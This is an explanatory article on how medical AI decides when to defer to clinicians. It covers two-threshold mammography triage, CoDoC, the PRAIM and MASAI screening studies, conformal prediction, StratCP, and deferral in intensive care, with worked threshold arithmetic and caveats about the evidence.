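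The table gives results for 2,793 cancers and 80,058 normal examinations from two German sites that had supplied no training data. The researchers weighted the cases to match the mix in real screening.

| Who decides | Sensitivity | Specificity | Examinations the software correctly settled as normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 87.2% | 93.4% | none |
| Software alone | 84.6% | 91.3% | 91.3% |
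| Both, thresholds at 97% and 98% | 89.8% | 94.3% | 63.0% |
| Both, thresholds at 97% and 97% | 90.6% | 93.7% | 63.0% |
| Both, thresholds at 98% and 98% | 90.7% | 93.7% | 53.1% |
| Both, thresholds at 95% and 99% | 86.8% | 95.9% | 73.8% |
| Both, thresholds at 99% and 95% | 93.3% | 91.0% | 44.5% |

The software was worse than a radiologist on both measures, yet the main combination beat either one alone. That is possible because the software decided only the examinations with extreme scores, where it was very accurate.

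Leibig and colleagues list sixteen pairs of thresholds, eight of which improved on the radiologist in both sensitivity and specificity. Two of the pairs, 97% with 97% and 98% with 98%, are almost equally accurate, but the 98% pair leaves radiologists with about ten more examinations to read in every hundred. A service choosing between them would therefore have to consider workload.

These gains depend on the simulation's assumption that the radiologist accepts every confident call the software makes, including the wrong ones. They also depend on the choice to include only cancers that screening had found. One radiologist's sensitivity of 87.2% therefore means 87.2% of the cancers that two radiologists found between them, and cancers that both missed did not affect the software's measured performance.

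### Why many thresholds fit a small set of cases

Only cases on which the software and the clinicians would disagree affect the choice of thresholds, because deferring a case on which they would agree changes only the workload.

Suppose the software and the clinicians disagree on five cases in a small tuning set (the past cases used to set the thresholds). The software was right on the cases that scored 0.12 and 0.83, and the clinicians were right on those that scored 0.31, 0.44 and 0.58. Deferring every case between 0.30 and 0.60 to the clinicians gets all five right, but so does deferring every case between 0.13 and 0.82. If 15% of future patients score between 0.13 and 0.30, lowering the bottom threshold from 0.30 to 0.13 raises the deferral rate by 15 percentage points, and the tuning set contains no evidence about whether the software or the clinicians do better in that range.

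Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues call this problem underspecification in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (2022). Screening is especially prone to it because the disease is rare. One of their American tuning sets had 7,074 examinations but only 26 cancers, so a few women's examinations could determine the threshold.

### How CoDoC chooses

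CoDoC (Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow), published in *Nature Medicine* in 2023, is a small add-on that decides when to accept an existing diagnostic model's answer and when to ask clinicians. It doesn't require retraining the diagnostic model or looking inside it. This matters in medicine because a regulator may have approved one fixed version of the model, and the manufacturer may not share the code.

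For each past case, CoDoC needs the model's score, the clinicians' recorded opinion, and the reference standard, such as a biopsy result. It never needs the image. Dvijotham and Cemgil (2023) say in *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare* that a few hundred cases are typically enough to train it.

In training, CoDoC first sorts the past cases into four groups by whether the patient had the disease and whether the clinicians flagged the case. It then estimates how the scores are distributed in each group using kernel density estimation, which replaces each case with a small hump centred on its score and adds the humps into a smooth curve. Wider humps give a smoother curve. The right width depends on the data, so the researchers chose the width that worked best on separate validation cases.

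The next choice is the weight λ, a number between 0 and 1 that determines how much sensitivity matters relative to specificity. Taking λ as the weight on sensitivity, CoDoC looks for the deferral policy with the highest value of

λ × sensitivity + (1 − λ) × specificity.

Let *z* be the model's score and θ its operating point, the score at which it starts to flag disease. Four curves describe the past cases:

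- *d*₊(*z*) is the density at *z* of diseased patients whom clinicians flagged, and *d*₋(*z*) is the density of those whom clinicians cleared. Together they cover all the diseased patients.
- *h*₊(*z*) and *h*₋(*z*) are the same for healthy patients whom clinicians flagged and cleared.

Below θ, the model clears everyone. Deferring to clinicians would catch some diseased patients but would also flag some healthy ones, so the advantage of deferring is

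*A*(*z*) = λ*d*₊(*z*) − (1 − λ)*h*₊(*z*).

At θ and above, the model flags everyone. Deferring would spare some healthy patients but would also clear some diseased ones, so the advantage is

*A*(*z*) = (1 − λ)*h*₋(*z*) − λ*d*₋(*z*).

CoDoC defers wherever the advantage *A*(*z*) is positive. The value of any deferral policy equals the value of using the model alone plus the total advantage over all the scores at which the policy defers. The best policy therefore defers at every score with a positive advantage and at none with a negative one.

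Threshold search applies the same rule to the raw cases without smoothing. No cases fall between two neighbouring scores, so any threshold in that gap does equally well. Smoothing gives definite thresholds, at the points where the advantage curve crosses zero. But it adds no new evidence, and it assumes that clinicians are about as accurate at a score of 0.2, where there are no cases, as at the nearest scores that have cases.

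### A worked example

Suppose a tuning set has 100 women with cancer and 10,000 without, the model flags scores of 0.5 and above, and λ is 0.5. The table uses four score bands instead of smooth curves to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Score | Women with cancer | Clinicians flagged | Women without cancer | Clinicians flagged | Effect of deferring on sensitivity | Effect on specificity | Advantage |
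|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 6 | 2 | 8,000 | 280 | +2 points | −2.8 points | −0.4 |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 14 | 9 | 1,400 | 150 | +9 points | −1.5 points | +3.75 |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | 20 | 18 | 500 | 120 | −2 points | +3.8 points | +0.9 |
| 0.8 and above | 60 | 51 | 100 | 50 | −9 points | +0.5 points | −4.25 |

The model alone and the clinicians alone each catch 80 cancers and raise 600 false alarms. CoDoC would defer the two middle bands, which contain 19% of the women, to the clinicians. The combination catches 87 cancers and raises 370 false alarms. The clinicians find 27 of those cancers (9 in one band and 18 in the other), and the model finds 60. Sensitivity rises from 80% to 87%, and specificity from 94% to 96.3%.

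The weight λ is easy to misread. Each woman with cancer makes up 1% of her group and each woman without it makes up 0.01% of hers, so with λ at 0.5, one missed cancer counts as much as 100 false alarms. Lowering λ to 0.2 would reduce that to 25 false alarms.

Raising λ to 0.7 would make CoDoC defer every score below 0.5, or 93% of the women, because clinicians would find two extra cancers in the lowest band and the formula doesn't account for their time. The penalty *c* in Chow's rule does account for it, but setting *c* also requires guessing at the next reader's mistakes, which CoDoC measures directly. Dvijotham and colleagues note that a service can add a penalty on the deferral rate.

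CoDoC can keep cases on which the model is unsafe. In the lowest band, the model misses all six cancers, but with λ at 0.5 CoDoC still keeps those cases because clinicians would have found only two of the cancers and recalled 280 healthy women. A deferral from CoDoC indicates that clinicians have done better than the model at that score, but it could be a poor guide to how often the model is wrong.

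### What CoDoC achieved in breast screening

The main test used mammograms from 25,856 women at two English screening centres between 2012 and 2015. Biopsies confirmed cancer in 414 of the women within 39 months, so this dataset, unlike the German one, includes cancers that the original screening missed. England uses double reading, in which two readers interpret each mammogram and sometimes a third settles the result.

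Dvijotham and colleagues report that CoDoC, deferring to double reading, produced 25% fewer false positives while detecting as many cancers. The workload fell by 66%, from 2.1 readings per woman to 0.7, which implies that CoDoC deferred about one third of cases.

The preprint's detailed results suggest a somewhat smaller drop in false positives, of about a fifth. Specificity rose from 96.1% to 96.9%, so the false-positive rate among women without cancer fell from 3.9% to 3.1%. Sensitivity was 68.3%, compared with 67.6% for double reading.

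A different setting of CoDoC raised sensitivity to 71.0% but lowered specificity to 95.1%. The researchers classed that specificity as non-inferior, meaning it was worse by no more than a set margin of 5 percentage points. That margin is wide for screening, because even a one-point drop in specificity raised the false-positive rate from 3.9% to 4.9%, so about a quarter more healthy women were called back.

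The same caution applies to the most striking claim about workload. CoDoC could also defer to a single reader, and in one setting it did so for only 15% of cases. Dvijotham and colleagues describe the result as more accurate than double reading. Its specificity was 0.4 points higher, which would spare about 100 women a false alarm, but its sensitivity was 64.4%, about 3 points lower. Out of 414 cancers, that is about 13 more missed, so whether this setting is an improvement depends on λ.

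CoDoC also did well on two American datasets, where one radiologist normally reads each mammogram. At New York University's hospital, with a diagnostic model from a different developer, it raised specificity from 84.5% to 90.9%, cut readings by 53% and kept sensitivity at 96.7%. The test set seems to have had only about 30 cancers, so 96.7% would be 29 of them, and one more miss would have lowered sensitivity by over 3 points. At a community screening centre whose patients were not in the diagnostic model's training data, CoDoC could raise either sensitivity from 50.0% to 56.9% or specificity from 88.0% to 91.2%, with roughly half as many readings.

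CoDoC's smoothing helped only where data were scarce. CoDoC and threshold search gave nearly identical results on the large English and tuberculosis datasets, but CoDoC did better on new cases in the New York data, which had only 26 cancers for tuning.

The researchers also looked at groups of English women by age and breast density. For women over 70, the diagnostic model had much lower specificity than the readers. CoDoC wasn't given the women's ages, but the scores alone were enough for it to defer more of these cases, and it recovered much of the lost specificity. It didn't outperform the readers for that group.

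### Tuberculosis: when deferring could not help

The tuberculosis study shows that a deferral system can be well designed and still offer no benefit. It used chest X-rays from 23,954 people who attended three screening centres in Dhaka, Bangladesh. In screening, a doctor or an AI system reads the X-ray to decide who needs Xpert, a more expensive genetic test of sputum. Everyone in the study had Xpert, so it could serve as the reference standard. Radiologists and five commercial AI products read the X-rays independently.

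The radiologists had a sensitivity of 89.4% and a specificity of 62.4%. The results for the products were as follows.

| Product | Alone: sensitivity, specificity | With CoDoC: sensitivity, specificity | Change in specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.9%, 65.6% | 90.5%, 68.3% | +2.7 points |
| 2 | 89.5%, 62.5% | 89.3%, 64.2% | +1.7 points |
| 3 | 89.7%, 62.7% | 89.2%, 67.7% | +5.0 points |
| 4 | 91.9%, 67.9% | 90.6%, 70.8% | +2.9 points |
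| 5 | 92.8%, 69.1% | 91.8%, 71.7% | +2.6 points |

Dvijotham and colleagues count the results for the first three products as real gains. For these products, CoDoC sent about a quarter to a third of the X-rays to a radiologist and avoided 3% to 10% more Xpert tests. With products 4 and 5, specificity rose by about as much, but sensitivity fell by a percentage point or more. Raising the score at which a product flags disease can produce the same kind of trade-off without CoDoC.

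To test whether a better deferral rule could have helped, the researchers let CoDoC defer in up to ten separate ranges of scores instead of one, and they trained it on the test cases themselves. Both changes favored CoDoC, so no rule based only on the score could be expected to do better on new patients. For products 4 and 5, even this version was barely more accurate than the product alone.

The advantage function shows why, since deferring helps only at scores where the radiologists do better than the product, and the two strongest products had hardly any such scores. Having radiologists read X-rays that a strong product had already scored as low risk would have found few extra patients. It would also have sent many people without tuberculosis for an Xpert test, because the radiologists flagged about 38% of such people.

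This limit applies to deferral by score. Two X-rays can have the same score for different reasons, and a radiologist might be better at reading one of them. A rule that used the image, the patient's history or the identity of the radiologist might find those cases.

The five products also show that a deferral rate doesn't measure how hard the cases are. The patients and radiologists were the same for all five, but CoDoC deferred about 34% of X-rays with product 1 and 26% with product 3, and the analysis gave almost no reason to defer any with products 4 and 5.

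### One average reader, and no live patients

CoDoC learns from the clinical opinion recorded for each case, regardless of who gave it, so its advantage function compares the software with an average of the readers in the tuning data. In Arizona, one pathologist deferred more than four times as often as another, and radiologists also differ in how readily they recall women and how many cancers they find.

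A deferral rule based on readers' average performance can be wrong for a particular reader. Suppose two readers split the cases in the worked example's 0.5 to 0.8 band evenly. One catches all 10 cancers and clears 200 of the 250 healthy women, while the other catches 8 of 10 and clears 180 of 250. Their combined results match the figures in the table, and CoDoC defers the whole band. Deferring to the first reader loses no cancers and raises specificity by 2 points. Deferring to the second lowers sensitivity by 2 points and raises specificity by 1.8 points, so with λ at 0.5 the second reader's cases should have stayed with the software.

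Dvijotham and colleagues also tested CoDoC with readers whose opinions were not used in training. It improved sensitivity, specificity or both for every reader, with average gains of 5.4 points in sensitivity and 0.9 in specificity. This is good evidence that CoDoC doesn't depend on the readers it was trained with. But the test compared CoDoC's results for each reader with that reader working alone, so it doesn't show that the same deferrals were best for all of them.

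All of these results are simulations on old records, and Dvijotham and Cemgil call the research "purely theoretical". When CoDoC deferred a mammogram, the researchers looked up what the readers had said about it during ordinary work. In a live service, those readers would see mostly doubtful cases instead of mostly normal ones, and clinicians can behave differently when they know that software has passed a case on. The English second readers could also see the first reader's opinion, so their recorded answers were not independent.

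### PRAIM: the two thresholds in German clinics

Vara's two-threshold approach has had a much larger test with real patients. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on PRAIM, a study at 12 German screening sites from July 2021 to February 2023. The analysis covers 461,818 women and 119 radiologists.

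Two radiologists read each mammogram independently. If either finds it suspicious, a consensus conference decides whether to recall the woman. Radiologists in PRAIM could use Vara's viewer for any examination. An examination was in the AI group if at least one of its two readers submitted the report through that viewer, and otherwise in the control group.

The viewer had two functions, one for each threshold:

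- **Normal triage** tagged examinations with very low scores as "normal" in the radiologist's worklist. The radiologist still read them.
- **The safety net** covered examinations with very high scores. The radiologist first read the images without help. If the radiologist called them unsuspicious, an alert appeared, marked the suspicious area and asked for a second look.

Examinations in between got no tag and no alert. Vara had used older data to set the thresholds so that about 60% of examinations would be tagged normal and 1.5% would trigger the safety net.

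In the PRAIM clinics, radiologists could overrule both of the software's functions, whereas the software's confident calls were final in the simulation by Leibig and colleagues. The safety net also reversed the usual order of deferral, since the software alerted the radiologist only after the radiologist had reached the opposite conclusion.

After statistical adjustment, screening detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the control group, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). The recall rates, 37.4 and 38.3 per 1,000, did not differ significantly. About 18% of recalled women in the AI group had cancer, compared with 15% in the control group.

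In the AI group, 3,959 examinations triggered the safety net, and the alert appeared for 2,233 of them. Radiologists accepted 1,077 alerts and rejected 1,156. The accepted alerts led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. Eisemann and colleagues write that these cancers would otherwise have been missed, but that may be a little too strong, because the other radiologist could have flagged some independently. Some of the rejected alerts may also have been for cancers, and only follow-up can show how many.

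Radiologists went on to read the examinations that the software tagged as normal, so their findings can be used to check how well the tag works as a confidence signal. They found 45 cancers among the 262,055 tagged examinations (0.17 per 1,000) and 2,836 among the other 199,763 (14.2 per 1,000), so the software was clearly sorting women by risk. The true number of cancers in the tagged group may be higher than 45, because any that the software and both radiologists missed would appear only later.

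Radiologists also spent less time on images tagged normal, a median of 16 seconds compared with 30 for untagged ones. If the tag made them less careful, they would have found fewer of the cancers the software missed. They did find fewer in the AI group, with 20 cancers in 154,891 tagged examinations compared with 25 in 107,164 in the control group, though the difference is of borderline statistical significance. But radiologists in the AI group recalled slightly more of the women with normal tags (1.2% compared with 1.1%), which doesn't suggest that they were accepting the tags without checking.

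Eisemann and colleagues also calculated that leaving the tagged examinations unread would have reduced reading work by 56.7%. The detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, and the recall rate 15.0% lower.

The 45 cancers were 1.6% of all those that screening found. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (2026), an editorial, describes a Norwegian simulation that reduced human reading further but missed a larger share of cancers. Across 30,724 examinations, the software would have cut human reading by about 70% and missed 2.7% of the cancers found at screening. The two studies used different software and types of image, so their results don't show how one system performs at two thresholds, but a service that raises its lower threshold should still expect less human reading and more missed cancers.

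### What voluntary use leaves uncertain

PRAIM did not randomly assign women to its two groups, and radiologists' choice of viewer depended on the software's findings, because the worklist showed the "normal" tag before they chose. Some radiologists read the tagged examinations in Vara's viewer, then switched to their usual one for the rest for practical reasons, such as the lack of a zoom function in Vara's viewer during part of the study. As a result, 59.4% of examinations in the AI group had normal tags, compared with 53.3% in the control group.

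The researchers learned of this during the study and changed their analysis. For each examination, they estimated the probability that someone would use the AI viewer, given the pair or team of readers and whether the image had a normal tag. They gave the most weight to examinations where that probability was near one half. This method, called overlap weighting, compares similar examinations, but readers who almost always or almost never used the software contribute little to the result, so the 17.6% is mainly an estimate for radiologists who switched between viewers.

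The adjustment made a large difference:

| | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers per 1,000 women, unadjusted | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers per 1,000 women, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Recalls per 1,000 women, unadjusted | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Recalls per 1,000 women, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 |

Before adjustment, the AI group's recall rate was about 16% higher than the control group's, even though the AI group had more normal tags, which should have lowered recalls. The most likely explanation is that the teams who used the software most would have recalled more women even without it. If so, differences between readers affected the raw recall rate more than the software did.

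Adjusting for the tag and the readers may not be enough. Radiologists may have moved particular cases to the other viewer because of how the images looked. The tag is also a crude summary of the score. Among examinations without a normal tag, 3.7% in the AI group had scores high enough to trigger the safety net, compared with 3.3% in the control group. Some of that difference could come from differences between sites, which adjusting for readers would account for. Any remaining difference would make the software look better than it is.

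When Eisemann and colleagues added age, breast density and screening round to the model, the 17.6% did not change. They also ran a placebo analysis, in which the effect should have been zero, and got 0.8%. That is reassuring, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −9.9% to 11.6%, so the analysis could have missed a moderate bias.

Even if the increase in detection is unbiased, some of it might not be useful. Of the one extra cancer detected per 1,000 women, about 0.6 was ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that has not spread into surrounding tissue and sometimes never would. Detection of invasive cancers rose by 7.8%, with a confidence interval that includes zero. If the software is finding dangerous cancers earlier, fewer women should develop interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings. The PRAIM team planned to check for this after two to three years of follow-up.

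### MASAI: one reader or two

The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned women to software-supported screening or ordinary double reading, and reported results for interval cancers. The software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, mammograms scoring 1 to 9 went to one radiologist and those scoring 10 went to two.

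At least one person therefore looked at every mammogram. The threshold determined how much human attention an examination received, and the single reader could still catch a mistake by the software.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, reported the trial's final results in January 2026. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women. The AI group had 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women and the control group had 1.76, a ratio of 0.88. Sensitivity was significantly higher with the software (80.5%) than without it (73.8%), and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports a 44% lower reading workload and 29% more cancers detected at screening.

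The trial shows that interval cancers are unlikely to have risen by more than 20%, the limit the researchers had set. The confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.65 to 1.18, so its upper end, an 18% rise, is close to that limit. The interval also includes 1, so the trial doesn't show that interval cancers fell, although news coverage described the result as a 12% reduction. The result is still important because the system removes the second reader from most examinations.

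MASAI tested the triage and the image marks together, so it can't show how much each contributed. It also tested only one threshold, between 9 and 10. The Straits Times' *AI screening helps catch aggressive breast cancers earlier, Swedish trial finds* notes that the trial used one AI system and one type of mammography machine, and that most of its radiologists were experienced. A single less experienced reader might catch fewer of the software's mistakes.

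Other researchers have since studied the bolder option of leaving low-risk mammograms unread. OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* describes a prospective trial of 31,301 women in which this strategy reduced radiologists' workload by 63.6%. That is close to the 63.0% of examinations that Leibig and colleagues' software had itself classified as normal in simulation.

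### Thresholds in a working service

A threshold that suits one clinic may not suit another, or the same clinic a few years later. *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning* (Xi and Golden, 2026) describes two studies of Google's mammography software in the British health service. In a retrospective test at five screening services, the researchers set the software's threshold separately for each service because the patients and the rules for second readings differed.

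They then ran the software on 9,266 new cases at 12 London sites, without letting it affect anyone's care. The new data differed from the historical data, so the researchers had to monitor the recall rate and adjust the operating point during the study. The recall rate is available within weeks, but cancers that a threshold misses can take years to appear. A service that adjusts its threshold based on the recall rate can therefore keep its workload steady without knowing whether its error rate has changed. Threshold search and CoDoC do not guarantee a limit on that error rate, while conformal methods try to provide such a guarantee.

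The second British study tested what happens when the software disagrees with a reader. It replaced the second human reader with the software and asked 22 mammography readers, working in pairs, to settle the cases that needed arbitration. Overall accuracy was no worse than with two human readers, and the number of human readings fell by an estimated 46%. But the arbitrators overruled the software on 93 women with cancer whom it had correctly flagged for recall. Most of these cancers were hard to see and had been found only between screenings or at the next one. CoDoC would count such cases against deferring only if its tuning data included the arbitrators' decisions and enough years of follow-up to show that those decisions were wrong.

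## Conformal methods: deferral thresholds with a stated error limit

Conformal methods, unlike threshold search and CoDoC, start with the highest error rate a hospital will accept. They then use past cases to find a deferral threshold that should keep errors within that limit.

Conformal prediction, the basic method, gives a set of possible diagnoses instead of a single one. It guarantees that the set will contain the true diagnosis in a chosen share of cases, such as 90%, as long as new cases resemble past ones. A set with one diagnosis can serve as an answer, and a set with several is a reason to defer. The method works with any software that can score its answers, including language models.

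### Finding the cut-off

Conformal prediction needs a calibration set, a group of cases with known diagnoses that the software was not trained on. For each case, the developer scores how poorly the true diagnosis fits the software's output. *Quantifying central canal stenosis prediction uncertainty in SpineNet with conformal prediction* gives the most common score, which is one minus the probability the software assigned to the true diagnosis.

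Suppose nine calibration slides have these scores, from best fit to worst:

0.03, 0.05, 0.08, 0.12, 0.20, 0.31, 0.44, 0.62, 0.91

On the last slide, the software gave the true diagnosis a probability of 9%. The hospital wants its sets to contain the true diagnosis 80% of the time. A new slide from the same source makes ten, and its score is equally likely to fall at any of the ten ranks. It therefore has an 80% chance of being among the lowest eight, which means it is no higher than the eighth calibration score, 0.62. The set should include every diagnosis with a score up to 0.62, or a probability of at least 38%. In general, with *n* calibration cases and a permitted miss rate of α, the cut-off is the calibration score at rank (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

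| Benign | Atypical | Malignant | Prediction set | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.07 | 0.03 | benign | answer |
| 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.05 | benign, atypical | defer |
| 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.30 | empty | defer |

*No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) notes that this score tends to produce small sets but can produce an empty one for an ambiguous case. An empty set can't contain the true label, so it counts as a miss, but it is still a clear reason to defer.

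Nine slides are too few for a useful 95% guarantee. The cut-off would have to be the tenth score, and there are only nine, so every set would have to include every diagnosis. A 95% cut-off needs at least 19 calibration cases. The 80% is an average over all the calibration sets the hospital might have drawn, and about one in five sets of nine slides would give a cut-off whose true rate is below 70%. With 1,000 cases, the true rate would usually be within about 2.5 percentage points of the target.

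In papers on conformal prediction, "coverage" means the rate at which prediction sets contain the true label, not the share of cases the system answers. A system can have 95% coverage and answer 10% of cases.

### Limiting errors among the answered cases

A hospital that reports a diagnosis only when the set contains just one, and defers the other cases, cares most about errors among the diagnoses it reports, which the guarantee doesn't limit. Suppose the hospital computes sets for 1,000 slides at the 95% rate, so about 50 sets omit the correct diagnosis. Large sets seldom omit it because they contain more diagnoses. If 400 sets contain a single diagnosis and all 50 errors are among them, 12.5% of the hospital's reported diagnoses are wrong and the guarantee still holds.

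The false discovery rate is the expected share of selected calls that are wrong, so a limit on it applies directly to the answered cases. It is similar to selective risk but often covers only one kind of call, such as "this tumour has the mutation".

*SafeImpute* (2026) describes a method called conformal selection that controls this rate. For each new patient, the method tests the hypothesis that the call would be wrong. In its simplest form, the p-value is

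(1 + number of wrong calibration calls with at least the same confidence) / (*n* + 1).

A small p-value means that the software has seldom been both this confident and wrong. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard method for testing many hypotheses at once, then determines how many patients to select. At each possible cut-off, it in effect multiplies the p-value by the number of new patients to estimate how many wrong calls would get through, then divides that estimate by the number selected.

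Suppose a hospital has 999 calibration cases, 100 new patients and a 5% limit on the false discovery rate. In calibration, the software made 12 wrong calls with a confidence of at least 0.90, so the p-value at that cut-off is 13/1,000 and the hospital should expect about 1.3 such wrong calls among its 100 patients. If 40 patients have calls with a confidence of at least 0.90, the estimated false discovery rate is 1.3 out of 40, or 3.3%. Lowering the cut-off to 0.85 might raise the number of patients to 55, but with 30 wrong calibration calls the estimate would be 3.1 out of 55, or 5.6%, which is over the limit.

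The full calculation needs the whole group of patients at once. *A Conformal Selection Framework for Individual Treatment Beneficiaries with Auxiliary External Data* (2026) notes that a hospital can compute each p-value as a patient arrives, but needs a different procedure for the final step to decide in real time. A pathology department that collects a day's slides could use the batch version, but an emergency department could not because it has to decide as patients arrive.

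### StratCP

StratCP sets a limit on wrong calls and produces prediction sets for the patients it defers. Zitnik Lab's *Act or Defer* describes the method, which Ying Jin, Intae Moon and Marinka Zitnik developed to run on top of existing medical foundation models (large models that developers can adapt to many tasks). The models need no retraining, but the hospital must supply expert-labelled calibration cases from the setting where it will use the software.

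StratCP first uses conformal selection to choose patients for immediate action within a stated error limit, such as 5%. It can do this separately for each disease status. It then gives each remaining patient a prediction set to guide further tests or an expert's review.

The second stage needs its own cut-off because deferred patients are harder to diagnose than average. StratCP applies the same selection rule to the calibration cases, discards those it would have acted on, and calibrates the sets on the rest. In the nine-slide example, suppose the hospital would have acted on the five slides with the lowest scores. The other four have scores of 0.31, 0.44, 0.62 and 0.91, and the 80% cut-off is now the fourth score, 0.91. A set must then include every diagnosis with a probability of at least 0.09, compared with 0.38 before. The slide in the last row of the table would go to the next reader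 with all three diagnoses listed instead of none.

The researchers tested StratCP with RETFound, a model for retinal images, and UNI, a model for tissue slides. The slides had only the routine stain, haematoxylin and eosin (H&E). One task was to predict whether a brain tumour had a mutation in the IDH genes. This mutation affects the diagnosis, and detecting it normally requires a further test. Another task was to identify patients with a diffuse glioma, a type of brain tumour, who would survive at least 18 months.

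| Task and measure | StratCP | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 39 eye conditions: patients selected | 119.2 | 97.5 (standard conformal prediction) |
| 39 eye conditions: selected calls that were wrong | 4.8% | 4.0% (standard conformal prediction) |
| IDH mutation: selected calls that were wrong | 4.6% | 9.6% (standard conformal prediction) |
| Glioma: selected patients who survived 18 months | 95.4% | 77.7% (most probable outcome) |
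| Glioma: patients selected | 36.6 | 2.1 (conformal selection without StratCP's changes) |

Standard conformal prediction gave a diagnosis, instead of deferring, whenever its prediction set contained only one. The error rate among these cases stayed within the 5% limit for eye conditions but went well over it for IDH mutations. This can happen because the method doesn't limit errors among single-diagnosis sets.

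In the eye results, StratCP used the whole error budget and selected about 22 more patients than the standard method. It also made roughly 1.8 more errors, so about 8% of the extra calls were wrong. This is compatible with an average error rate of 4.8% across all selected patients. Chow's rule applies to each patient separately, so with a deferral penalty of 0.05 it would have deferred many of those 22.

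Prediction sets can also group diagnoses that make little sense together, such as the mildest and most severe stages of an eye disease. StratCP has an optional step that uses clinical guidelines to favour related diagnoses, such as neighbouring stages, while still meeting the target rate.

*From predictions to error-controlled decisions* (Jin, Moon and Zitnik) estimates that diagnosing glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour, from the routine stain alone would save about 8.7 laboratory days and $1,650 per case. Its estimate of annual savings in the United States is $12.5 million, which implies about 7,600 patients. If errors reached the 5% limit, about 380 of those patients would have the wrong diagnosis and no molecular test to correct it. A hospital might prefer to spend the $1,650 per case to avoid those errors. The paper lists prospective trials as future work, so nobody yet knows how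 pathologists would use these stain-based diagnoses.

A limit on false discoveries also doesn't limit missed disease, because software that selected nobody would meet it. A second paper titled *Act or Defer* applies StratCP to health records to predict outcomes such as new pancreatic cancer, and reports the largest gains on rarer and higher-stakes classes. Those gains depend on setting a separate limit for each class.

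### When the average hides a failure

Suppose 20 of 1,000 patients have a rare cancer. Prediction sets with a 95% guarantee may miss 50 of the 1,000 diagnoses, which could include all 20 cancers. Calibrating separately on patients with the cancer makes the guarantee apply to that group, but a 95% cut-off needs at least 19 of them, and at 2% prevalence a hospital would need about 950 calibration cases to find that many. Even then, the cut-off would be the worst score among the 19.

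The same problem affects any group whose cases are harder than average, such as patients with unusual anatomy. A developer can calibrate separately for a few large groups. But each patient belongs to many groups at once, and no method can guarantee the target rate for every combination of age, history and image quality without further assumptions.

A new hospital breaks the guarantee in a different way, because the calculation assumes that calibration cases and new cases are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. This assumption made all ten ranks equally likely in the nine-slide example. If the new slides come from a laboratory with a darker stain, nearly all their scores may be above 0.62.

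One of the researchers behind TRUECAM, conformal software for lung cancer slides, describes this risk in VUMC News, from Vanderbilt University Medical Center. The way an institution collects and stains specimens can lead a model to make a confident mistake. TRUECAM's guarantee, stated in *Implementing trust in non-small cell lung cancer diagnosis*, depends on the same assumption of exchangeability, and the system adds a check for slides unlike those it was built for.

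*Silent Failure of Conformal Risk Certificates Under Imaging-Site Shift* (2026) examined software that traces blood vessels in retinal photographs, with a conformal limit on the expected share of vessel it would miss. The photographs came from three public databases, each with its own camera and population, and the limit did not carry over between them. Although the study did not test diagnosis, a diagnostic threshold would rest on the same assumption, that new cases resemble those used to set the limit. A hospital can't tell from the conformal calculation alone that this assumption has failed, so it would need a separate check.

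### Deferral in intensive care

Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction*, tested whether deferring uncertain cases helped software identify 25 conditions in intensive-care patients. Their main model, MedFuse, combined health records with chest X-rays. They deferred cases at a range of uncertainty thresholds and measured how well the model ranked the remaining cases.

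The two measures were AUROC and AUPRC. AUROC is the chance that the model gives a patient with the condition a higher probability than a patient without it. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. AUPRC is higher when more of the patients the model ranks highest have the condition.

| Condition | AUROC, all cases | AUROC, averaged over deferral thresholds | AUPRC, all cases | AUPRC, averaged over deferral thresholds |
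|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acute kidney failure | 0.761 | 0.804 | 0.589 | 0.634 |
| Coronary atherosclerosis | 0.776 | 0.835 | 0.651 | 0.723 |
| Other upper respiratory disease | 0.649 | 0.532 | 0.098 | 0.054 |
| Average of all 25 | 0.739 | 0.705 | 0.449 | 0.396 |

Deferral improved the ranking for the first two conditions but worsened it for the third, and on average it did harm. The overall calibration error would not have predicted this. For upper respiratory disease it was 0.68%, the lowest of the 25 conditions, but among patients who had the disease the error was 92%, the highest of the 25. Lechuga López and colleagues found that conditions with a high calibration error among the patients who had them tended to do worse under deferral, and the same pattern appeared in two other models.

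They attribute the failures to miscalibration that differs by class, but their measure can be high even for perfectly calibrated software. Suppose 6% of patients have a disease and the software gives every patient a 6% probability of having it. These probabilities are calibrated, but for the patients who have the disease, the software assigns a 94% probability to a negative answer that is always wrong, so the class-specific error is 94%. A high value may simply mean that the disease is rare and the software can't distinguish the patients who have it, which recalibration wouldn't fix.

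Deferral can also lower AUPRC and AUROC while sending the right patients to clinicians. When a disease is rare, nearly all the predicted probabilities are low, so the most uncertain cases, those closest to 50%, are the patients most likely to be ill. Suppose 60 of 1,000 patients have the disease and 40 of the 60 are among the 200 most uncertain. Deferring those 200 sends two thirds of the ill patients to a clinician. The software is left with 20 ill patients among 800, most of them with low probabilities, so both AUPRC and AUROC are likely to fall. Neither measures how many ill patients are missed, so a hospital would need to count them with and without deferral to know whether the policy did harm.

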